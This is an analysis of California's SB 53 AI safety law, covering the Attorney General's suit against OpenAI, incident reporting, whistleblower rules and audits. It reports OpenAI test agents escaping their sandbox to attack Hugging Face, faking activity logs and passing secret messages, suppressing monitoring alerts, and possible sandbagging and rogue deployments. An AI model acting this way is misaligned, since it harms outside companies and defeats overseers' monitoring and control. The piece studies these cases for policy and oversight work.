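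Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. On 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents. His office added in its press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. The office has also been building more in-house expertise through a programme on AI oversight and accountability, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which draws on an interview Bonta gave to Reuters. Staff with that expertise could compare frameworks with transparency reports without waiting for a complaint, although SB 53 does not require them to.

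Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit brings one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither is a direct claim for SB 53's civil penalty.

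The state had already concluded that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). That conclusion alone would not have ruled out a claim that OpenAI had broken its framework, because the duty to comply with the framework applies whether or not an incident is reportable. But the state would have had to identify a promise about the testing environment and show that OpenAI had broken it. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair conduct as well as unlawful and fraudulent conduct, so the state can argue that the testing was unfair regardless of what OpenAI had promised.

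Part of the case closely resembles a complaint under SB 53's ban on false statements. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents were escaping. To use SB 53, he would have had to connect those assurances to catastrophic risk, which the law defines by high thresholds for casualties and damage. OpenAI could also have relied on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

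The remedies also differ. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a false statement or violates its own framework faces only a fine, and the law mentions court orders only in its whistleblower protections. In the November suit, the state is seeking court orders that would change OpenAI's conduct and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The state can seek these remedies because SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws intact.

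The civil penalties in the suit are much smaller per violation than SB 53's maximum. Xinhua reports a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of misleading statements, and the orders and lost profits might cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

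OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court had ruled on the allegations when these accounts were published, at the time the state filed the suit.

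The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If so, voluntary publication left out most of them. IBTimes UK cautions that these were cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and SB 53 does not require developers to publish a list of incidents, so the gap does not by itself prove a violation.

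Still, if the figures are right, the state learned of about three times as many incidents by asking questions as OpenAI had publicly disclosed. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI had not answered some of the office's detailed questions, so the state did not know the full extent of the problem when it sued.

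## Incident reporting and whistleblower protection under SB 53

SB 53 gives California two ways to learn what a developer has left out of its published documents. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects some employees from retaliation if they take concerns to the Attorney General. The state's figure of more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents came from the Attorney General's own investigation, not from either of these channels.

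### Which incidents count

A critical safety incident is any one of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

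Except in cases of deception, a developer must report an incident only after it has caused harm. The amount of harm required depends on the type of incident. A single injury, such as a broken arm, is enough if it results from tampering with model weights or from loss of control, whereas a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of California's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the office until the theft caused a death or injury. That might take years, and investigators might never trace the injury back to the theft. An earlier version of the bill required developers to report a theft even if it had harmed no one, but according to the San Francisco Public Press, legislators added the physical harm requirement in late amendments in 2025. Outsiders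 are unlikely to notice a theft that leaves the original files in place, so the state especially needs developers to report it.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, even if no one was injured. It covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways: a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, the weights escaped or were stolen, important technical or administrative controls failed, or someone used the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm. Developers could still have disputed whether an incident had demonstrably increased the risk, but the state would have been entitled to reports of many more near misses.

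### Deadlines and confidentiality

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, the period Anthropic requested for SB 1047 in 2024. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not cover every imminent danger. Suppose a developer loses control of a model that is interfering with hospital equipment, but no patient has been harmed. The danger is imminent, but loss of control does not qualify until it injures someone. SB 53 would therefore require a report within 24 hours only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Most companies would presumably report the danger anyway, and another law might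 require them to.

A report to the office can be very short. The developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, briefly describe it and say whether it involved internal use of the model. In the Lawfare commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that this would leave the state without answers to the most useful questions, including how secure the test environment was, how quickly the company noticed the problem, whether it had seen similar incidents before and whether the danger was over. SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand further details.

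Members of the public can also report incidents through the secure portal that developers use, which is described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A company attacked by an AI agent could therefore file a report itself. However, Cal OES must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public, and an outsider will rarely know enough about a developer's systems to explain why an event qualifies.

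Incident reports are exempt from the Public Records Act. The office and the Attorney General may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The provision also covers reports from protected employees, but it does not mention the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to the office. Arnold and Llerena think such limits on sharing are a mistake because the most capable models are often ones not yet released.

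From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report may contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Legislators might learn, for example, that there were three incidents involving deception, but not which companies were involved. If developers conclude that none of their incidents qualify for reporting, the office may have no incidents to include.

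### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to a hacking test OpenAI had set them. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents had caused it. Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion to the state depends on whether it meets one of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

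The definition concerning model weights does not fit the incident. The agents were trying to get test answers, and the published accounts do not describe a theft of any frontier model's weights. Even such a theft would have met the definition only if it had led to a death or an injury.

The intrusion comes closer to being a catastrophic risk that materialised, at least in the type of conduct involved. SB 53's definition includes conducting a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents appear to have done both. But the damage was far too small to qualify. Arnold and Llerena describe limited financial harm and no physical injury.

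The agents also escaped OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A developer could repeatedly lose control of its models without having to report it to the state, as long as nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive the developer in the way the law specifies.

Deception is the only remaining definition under which OpenAI might have had to report. When Arnold and Llerena examined the case in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to complete the task. By late August there was evidence of concealment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. Developers use such logs to monitor their models, so faking them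 looks like deception aimed at that monitoring.

SB 53's exception for evaluations is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably falls outside the exception. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test invites a model to get past security controls of every kind, so getting past the company's own was part of what the test elicited. That would be a very broad reading of the exception, since the test was meant to keep the hacking inside the closed environment.

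The exception also applies only to the definition about deception. If a model had injured someone during a test, the developer would have had to report the loss of control, whatever the test was for.

The hardest condition is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not specify the baseline for that increase. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed before July, there is a good argument that the condition was met, because hundreds of agents had just attacked an outside company without instructions to do so. The state's lawsuit raises the possibility of attacks on hospitals and power grids, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more consequential, and that this intrusion was far from causing mass injury. On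 their reading, an incident would have to show a closer connection to a catastrophe.

The case is therefore closer than the first news reports implied, but a developer could reasonably have concluded in July that it did not have to report. It is less clear what OpenAI should have done in August. The 15 days run from when a company discovers the critical safety incident, and the law does not make clear whether that means learning of the event or learning the facts that make it reportable. If the faked logs made the event reportable, OpenAI would have had a new deadline under the second reading.

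Boone describes another possible case, in which OpenAI reported in early October that it had found agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that did this while working on ordinary tasks would fall outside the exception for evaluations. The developer would still have to decide whether switching off an alert is a "deceptive technique" and whether the event demonstrated a materially higher risk.

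### What the officials said

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke more than two weeks before METR's findings about the logs appeared, so his answer does not settle how the law applies to the facts that later became public. An office spokesperson afterwards told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is right, but it does not explain which condition this incident failed to meet.

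It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported any incident to the office in 2026. Companies can report as a precaution, and Snow's remark does not rule out that one did. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the intrusion, but the passage KQED relays does not identify them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards and that none of these events triggered California's law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had written the 2030 audit clause, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

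Her uncertainty arises because the developer decides whether an incident qualifies, and sends nothing if it decides that it doesn't. The office then has no report that might prompt it to question the decision. Failing to report a qualifying incident can bring a civil penalty, but only if the state finds out about the incident.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. He is probably right about the reporting requirement. The agents acted in a way nobody had requested and the controls around the test failed, so OpenAI could have disputed only whether the risk of a critical harm had demonstrably increased. The company would also have had much less time to decide whether to report, because the deadline was 72 hours.

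There are two arguments for a high threshold. Developers test their models constantly, and an office that received every odd result might overlook the important ones. Companies might also look less hard for problems if each discovery led to paperwork and suspicion. To address the second problem, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also note that SB 53 requires very little information, so a wider definition would add little to companies' workload. If developers report only events that have already killed people or caused enormous damage, the state will mostly receive reports of events it already knows about from the news.

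OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to propose wider reporting that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, but concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

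The agencies' recommendations appeared in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives their title as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they include wider incident reporting and a cut in the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline, since a shorter deadline would not have produced a report about Hugging Face if the intrusion did not qualify. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

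### Who may speak, and to whom

SB 53's main whistleblower protection applies to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the pathogen example, the two biologists who grade the model's answers would almost certainly qualify if they work for the developer. A software engineer who notices that they graded the wrong version of the model might not. This part of the law would not protect biologists who work for an outside laboratory, even if they did the same grading.

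A covered employee may disclose information if she has reasonable cause to believe it shows that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, false statements or incidents. She may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the state's existing whistleblower hotline.

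SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before it causes harm, or a violation of the law that has hurt no one. For example, if a developer promised 200 pathogen questions in its framework and asked none, a covered employee could report it immediately. The San Francisco Public Press reported that employees mostly have to wait until harm has occurred, but the enacted text does not support this. The requirement of prior injury is part of the definition of a critical safety incident, which the whistleblower provisions use to determine whose job is covered, not what an employee may disclose.

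Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the newspaper that an employee would need a crystal ball to show that a risk would cause enough damage. This overstates the burden, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it, which is much less than proof. But she has a point about smaller dangers. An employee who fears that a lawful practice could kill five people is not warning of a catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not protect her for reporting it. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which could matter to an employee worried about military use.

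Employees outside the covered group still have some protection under section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older law that SB 53 preserves. It forbids retaliation against employees who report violations of law, including violations of SB 53, to certain recipients. An engineer without safety duties could report the missing pathogen tests under this law. She would have more difficulty if the framework promised no such tests, because the developer's conduct might be dangerous but legal. SB 53's own protection for reports of danger is most valuable in this situation, but only covered employees receive it.

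SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. Its list of recipients does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although that office accepts incident reports from the public. An employee who used the public portal would probably have to rely on section 1102.5 if her employer punished her for it. Reporting to the Attorney General, who is on the list, is safer.

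### The internal channel and the burden of proof

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a danger or a violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done, so it needs a way to reply to someone it cannot identify.

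At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. Sharing them could make it harder for the company to defend later false statements, which SB 53 excuses if a developer makes them reasonably and in good faith. For example, if a biologist reports in April that the pathogen tests never took place, and the directors read her report in June, the company will struggle to defend a statement in July that it completed the tests.

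A covered employee can sue a developer that punishes her for a disclosure. She must first show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not have been the main reason. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. Suppose a biologist reports missing tests and loses her job two weeks later in a round of layoffs. The developer's defense would be much stronger if it had listed her for dismissal a month before the report than if it had added her name afterwards.

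A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether refusing it would make other employees afraid to speak. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may recover her lawyers' fees. But SB 53's civil penalty does not cover retaliation, so enforcement under these provisions depends largely on employees being willing to sue their employers.

The law also bars a developer from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a U.S. Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff had risked losing their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company. The San Francisco Public Press noted that SB 53 does not explicitly address such threats. A contract that threatened a covered employee's equity to stop her from going to the Attorney General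 would probably still be illegal, but one that only stopped her from criticising the company in public might not be.

### The exclusion of contractors

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 1047 also protected more people than the law that Newsom signed. It covered employees whether or not they had safety duties, and it counted as employees the contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. The Working Group had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties in its 2025 report.

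Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended limiting the protections to the narrower group. He told the newspaper that if too many people had the protections, more might use them unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. Limiting who can receive disclosures already addresses much of this concern. A contractor who could disclose information only to the Attorney General would not be making it public, and the Public Records Act exemption could cover the contractor's report as it covers an employee's.

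SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, who are well placed to notice problems. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and the outside specialists who test models for dangerous abilities are usually contractors too. Under SB 53 a developer can have either its own staff or an outside laboratory grade the pathogen answers, but the law does not protect graders at an outside laboratory. The newspaper found that comparable laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors. The November 2026 recommendations would extend California's AI protections to contractors and former employees.

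The best-known warnings from AI company employees in 2026 were public. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans, and more than 1,000 employees of leading companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown. SB 53 protects disclosures to a list of recipients that does not include the public. According to NPR, California's lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. A rule or contract that kept covered employees from going to the Attorney General would violate SB 53, but NPR's account does not give enough detail to tell whether OpenAI used one.

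Reports from covered employees to the Attorney General are confidential, like incident reports. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature an annual summary of the employee reports, anonymised and aggregated. The summary could show how many employees came forward, although a low number might mean either that companies behaved well or that employees were afraid to report.

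### Compared with a scheduled audit

Incident reporting reveals serious harm sooner than an audit would. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a death that its model caused, while an annual auditor under SB 1047 might not have finished a report for more than a year. But a developer that skips its pathogen tests does not have to file an incident report if no one is hurt.

In that case, a whistleblower is a better substitute for the auditor, and may know more than the auditor would. If a manager signs the grading form for an absent biologist, an auditor can discover this only by checking the form against other records, such as her leave. The biologist knows as soon as she sees her name on the form. She may also have heard the manager explain why he did it, which no document would record.

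However, a whistleblower has to know what the framework promised, realise that the company broke the promise, and accept the risk of reporting it. Margaret Mitchell, who led an AI ethics team at Google until the company fired her, told the same Senate committee that a whistleblower faces a rich company's lawyers alone. SB 53 improves a whistleblower's chances in court, but it cannot stop colleagues from resenting her or help her find another job. An auditor has a commercial reason to be lenient with a client, but she does not need unusual courage to examine its records, because the client hired her to do so.

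An auditor who examines a company's records and finds no violation provides some evidence that the company complied, but when the state receives no reports from companies or employees, it cannot tell whether nothing happened, nobody noticed a problem, or nobody was willing to report one.

Even after receiving a report or a tip, the state may struggle to obtain the company's records. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing CyberScoop, reports that the state's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. SB 1047 would have given auditors a legal right to unredacted materials every year, even without an accident or a lawsuit.

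## Auditor supply, standards and access

The Assembly committee delayed SB 53's audits until 2030 because it feared there were too few qualified auditors, but it did not estimate how many California would need. Its fear covered three separate problems: there might be too few people with the right skills, no agreed standard for them to apply, or no way for them to see the records and models they had to examine. Training more auditors would help only with the first.

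### How many auditors California needed

A reasonable low figure is five, the number of companies that the San Francisco Public Press counted under the final law's main duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) refers to safety policies from the same five and from Microsoft and Amazon. Adding those two, plus three more for foreign developers and companies with revenue between the July draft's $100 million threshold and the final $500 million, gives a high figure of ten. This is probably generous, because a company counts only if one of its models meets the computing threshold, and publishing a safety policy doesn't show that one does.

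Both SB 1047 and the 2030 clause required each developer to have one audit a year, however many models it had. Any estimate of the audit team's size is a guess, but it might have eight members: a lead auditor, two compliance specialists, two engineers who understand model testing, a security specialist, a biologist, and someone to review the others' work.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
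| Developers | 5 | 10 |
| Audits a year | 5 | 10 |
| Team size | 8 | 8 |
| Length of each audit | 3 months | 6 months |
| Full-time staff needed if audits are spread over the year | 10 | 40 |
| Staff needed if all the audits run at once | 40 | 80 |

The low estimate works out at two years of one person's time per audit. Brundage and colleagues give a rough estimate of $1 million or more for an audit lasting several months, which would pay for two years of work at $500,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, all the audits together would cost $5 million to $20 million a year.

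Even if each team had to be three times as large, the state would need at most 240 people. It should be easy to find 20 compliance specialists, but harder to find 20 engineers and ten biologists at the same time, because many of the people who know these models best have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues note that many such experts own shares in frontier developers and excluding all of them could leave too few. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the client but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

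### Who could do the work

METR has the longest public record of this kind of work. Between February and August 2026 it reviewed two of Anthropic's risk assessments, investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and ran a pilot study of four of the five companies on the newspaper's list. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and published its software for running large numbers of evaluations, which at least one government unit could use (METR, 2026).

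METR's specialists are good at judging what a model can do and whether a developer's argument about risk makes sense, but finding out whether a manager signed a form for an absent biologist requires different training. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. So it can't pay for more staff by selling more assessments.

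| Possible auditor | Relevant experience | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Reviews of risk reports, model evaluations, an incident investigation | Compliance and physical security specialists |
| Apollo Research | Tests of whether models deceive their developers | Compliance, security and biology specialists |
| Government institutes in the UK and US | Tests of models before release | Staff to examine company controls, and authority to work for California |
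| Security firms | Breaking into clients' systems with permission, to find weaknesses | Specialists in model evaluation and compliance |
| Accounting firms | Checking records and internal controls | Specialists in models and security |
| Law firms | Interpreting legal duties and interviewing staff | Specialists in models and security |

OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models. They have the technical skill, but a developer might reasonably refuse to show a competitor its unreleased models and security plans.

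None of these organisations has to carry out a whole audit alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, or that a large professional services firm could partner with an AI assessment group. The July 2025 clause would have allowed this, so an accounting firm could have led an audit of the pathogen tests and hired two biologists to explain the grading sheets.

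Government institutes are less suitable as the main auditors. Brundage and colleagues think most governments would struggle to retain enough experts and keep up with new models. California also cannot order a British or federal agency to audit a company. These institutes could still run the most sensitive tests, especially those involving secret information about weapons.

### What an auditor needs to reach an opinion

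An auditor gives an opinion for others to rely on. She needs criteria to judge the company against, evidence of what it did, and a view of which failures are large enough to matter. She must also state her level of assurance, meaning how confident she is in the conclusion.

In a compliance audit, the developer's own protocol supplies most of the criteria. If the developer commits to 200 pathogen questions and two graders, the auditor can check for both. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to support a broader opinion about safety. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It helps organisations find and manage risks, but it doesn't set a limit on how many useful answers about pathogens a model may give.

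Standards for how assessors should work have developed faster. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has produced one called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues say it requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, prohibits payment that depends on the result, and lets assessors choose their own methods. A state could require auditors to follow AEF-1, but they would still need criteria for judging the developer.

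Evidence usually comes from a sample, because an auditor cannot check everything. Suppose a developer ran 50 tests last year, and in five of them a manager signed for an absent grader. If the auditor picks ten tests at random, the chance that she misses all five is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46), or about 31 percent.

She therefore has a 69 percent chance of picking at least one bad form, or 93 percent if she checks 20 tests. She must also recognise the problem when she sees it, which may mean comparing the form with the grader's leave records. The calculation also assumes that the developer has shown her all 50 tests, because no sample can include a form that the developer has hidden.

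Auditors call the question of which failures matter "materiality". Financial auditors can often set the threshold as a sum of money. AI auditors have no equivalent, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus even on how large a change in a model should invalidate an earlier conclusion. The 2030 clause gave no threshold beyond the word "substantially".

### The four AI Assurance Levels

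Auditors in other industries distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier developers. The cost estimates are rough, and the dates are when the group thought, as of January 2026, that each level might become possible.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What she could detect | Cost | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
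| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the company's documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internal workings, decision records and past incidents, plus interviews across the company | Carelessness, selective reporting, and differences between policy and practice | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
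| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

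The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments, and they say AAL-4 is not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out or promote assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI. They may therefore be optimistic about how soon the field will be ready.

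California's compliance audits would not have matched any one level exactly. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her and can't detect differences between its documents and what its staff did, so she would probably accept the form that the manager signed. An AAL-2 auditor would interview the graders and compare the form with other records. A California auditor would have needed the same records and interviews, but not AAL-2's access to a model's internal workings. The audit would have been technically simpler than an AAL-2 audit, though perhaps not much cheaper.

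Auditors at the first two levels look mainly for mistakes and are less likely to catch fraud. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose vehicles detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI developer could similarly show auditors a safer model than the one it sells. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the model they are shown is the one being sold, but they would still assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving them.

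That limit weakens the case for audits only somewhat, because they would still catch unintentional failures, which may be more common than fraud in companies that release new models every few months.

### Checking a protocol and judging it

An auditor can read the test logs to find out whether a developer asked its 200 pathogen questions. To decide whether 200 questions were enough, she would need to know whether they covered the most dangerous steps in making a weapon and whether the testers had brought out everything the model could do. She would also have to consider whether the model had deliberately performed badly on the test, which is known as "sandbagging". Specialists still disagree about how to measure these things.

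An auditor's correct finding that a developer followed its protocol in March will still be true in December, but a finding that the model was safe may no longer hold. The developer might connect the model to new software or relax a filter, and the model could then give help that it refused in March. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and to withdraw or lower their assurance when those conditions change.

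A state could thus require compliance audits some years before it requires auditors to judge whether a protocol is good enough. The 2030 clause covered only compliance, the easier task, while SB 1047 would have required both from 2026.

Compliance auditors would have had their own difficulties. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the company and its critics disagreed about what a passage of its framework meant, and an auditor might have been able to report only that the passage was unclear. An auditor could also have checked the best-known model thoroughly but missed a riskier one that only employees used, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". To avoid it, the auditor would have needed a complete list of the developer's models before choosing which ones to check.

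There is little direct evidence about how well such audits would work, because outside assessors have mostly tested models or reviewed a developer's argument that its risks are low. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern themselves. Hardly anyone has published a check of whether a developer kept its promises. METR has instead worked on the harder question of whether the risks are low, and its reviews provide limited assurance.

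### What outsiders were allowed to see

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic provided an unredacted copy and a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and its employees answered METR's questions in writing and in interviews. Brundage and colleagues count this review as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

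METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared an unredacted version dated 11 February and then a revised one on 3 March, and METR published reviews of both on 12 March. METR had nine days to review the revised version, although it already knew most of the argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. The review also covers the passages Anthropic removed from the public version, so readers had an outside opinion on material they couldn't see.

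In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report, on the risks of models automating AI research. METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026). Each of these reviews responded to a case that Anthropic had written. METR could point out gaps in the argument, but Anthropic had chosen the subject and assembled the evidence.

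METR had more control in its pilot study of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw "chain of thought", the text it writes while working through a problem. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

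The companies had no right to approve the final report, an arrangement METR described as an improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could remove confidential information about themselves, and any company could leave without the public knowing. METR admits that its wish to keep good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It objected only to the more serious redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor closely related to its conclusions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

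A company that performed badly could therefore have withdrawn before publication, though all four stayed. If the audit had been required by law, withdrawing would have been illegal. However, METR published its findings, whereas under the 2030 clause the public would have received only anonymised information.

### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders unusually close access after the Hugging Face intrusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

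OpenAI invited the investigators for two days. They returned for two more after asking how the company had assembled the data, and for another two after reporting that the data was incomplete. They did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was part of an agent's name. If OpenAI had allowed only the first two days, they might have published that mistake.

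To read all the transcripts on the premises in six days, each investigator would have had to finish about 72 long ones a day. Instead, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, and METR warns that these agents were often unreliable. An annual auditor would have more time, but would also have too much to read if a developer's records ran to millions of pages.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI let it publish only 30, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is still better than having to trust OpenAI.

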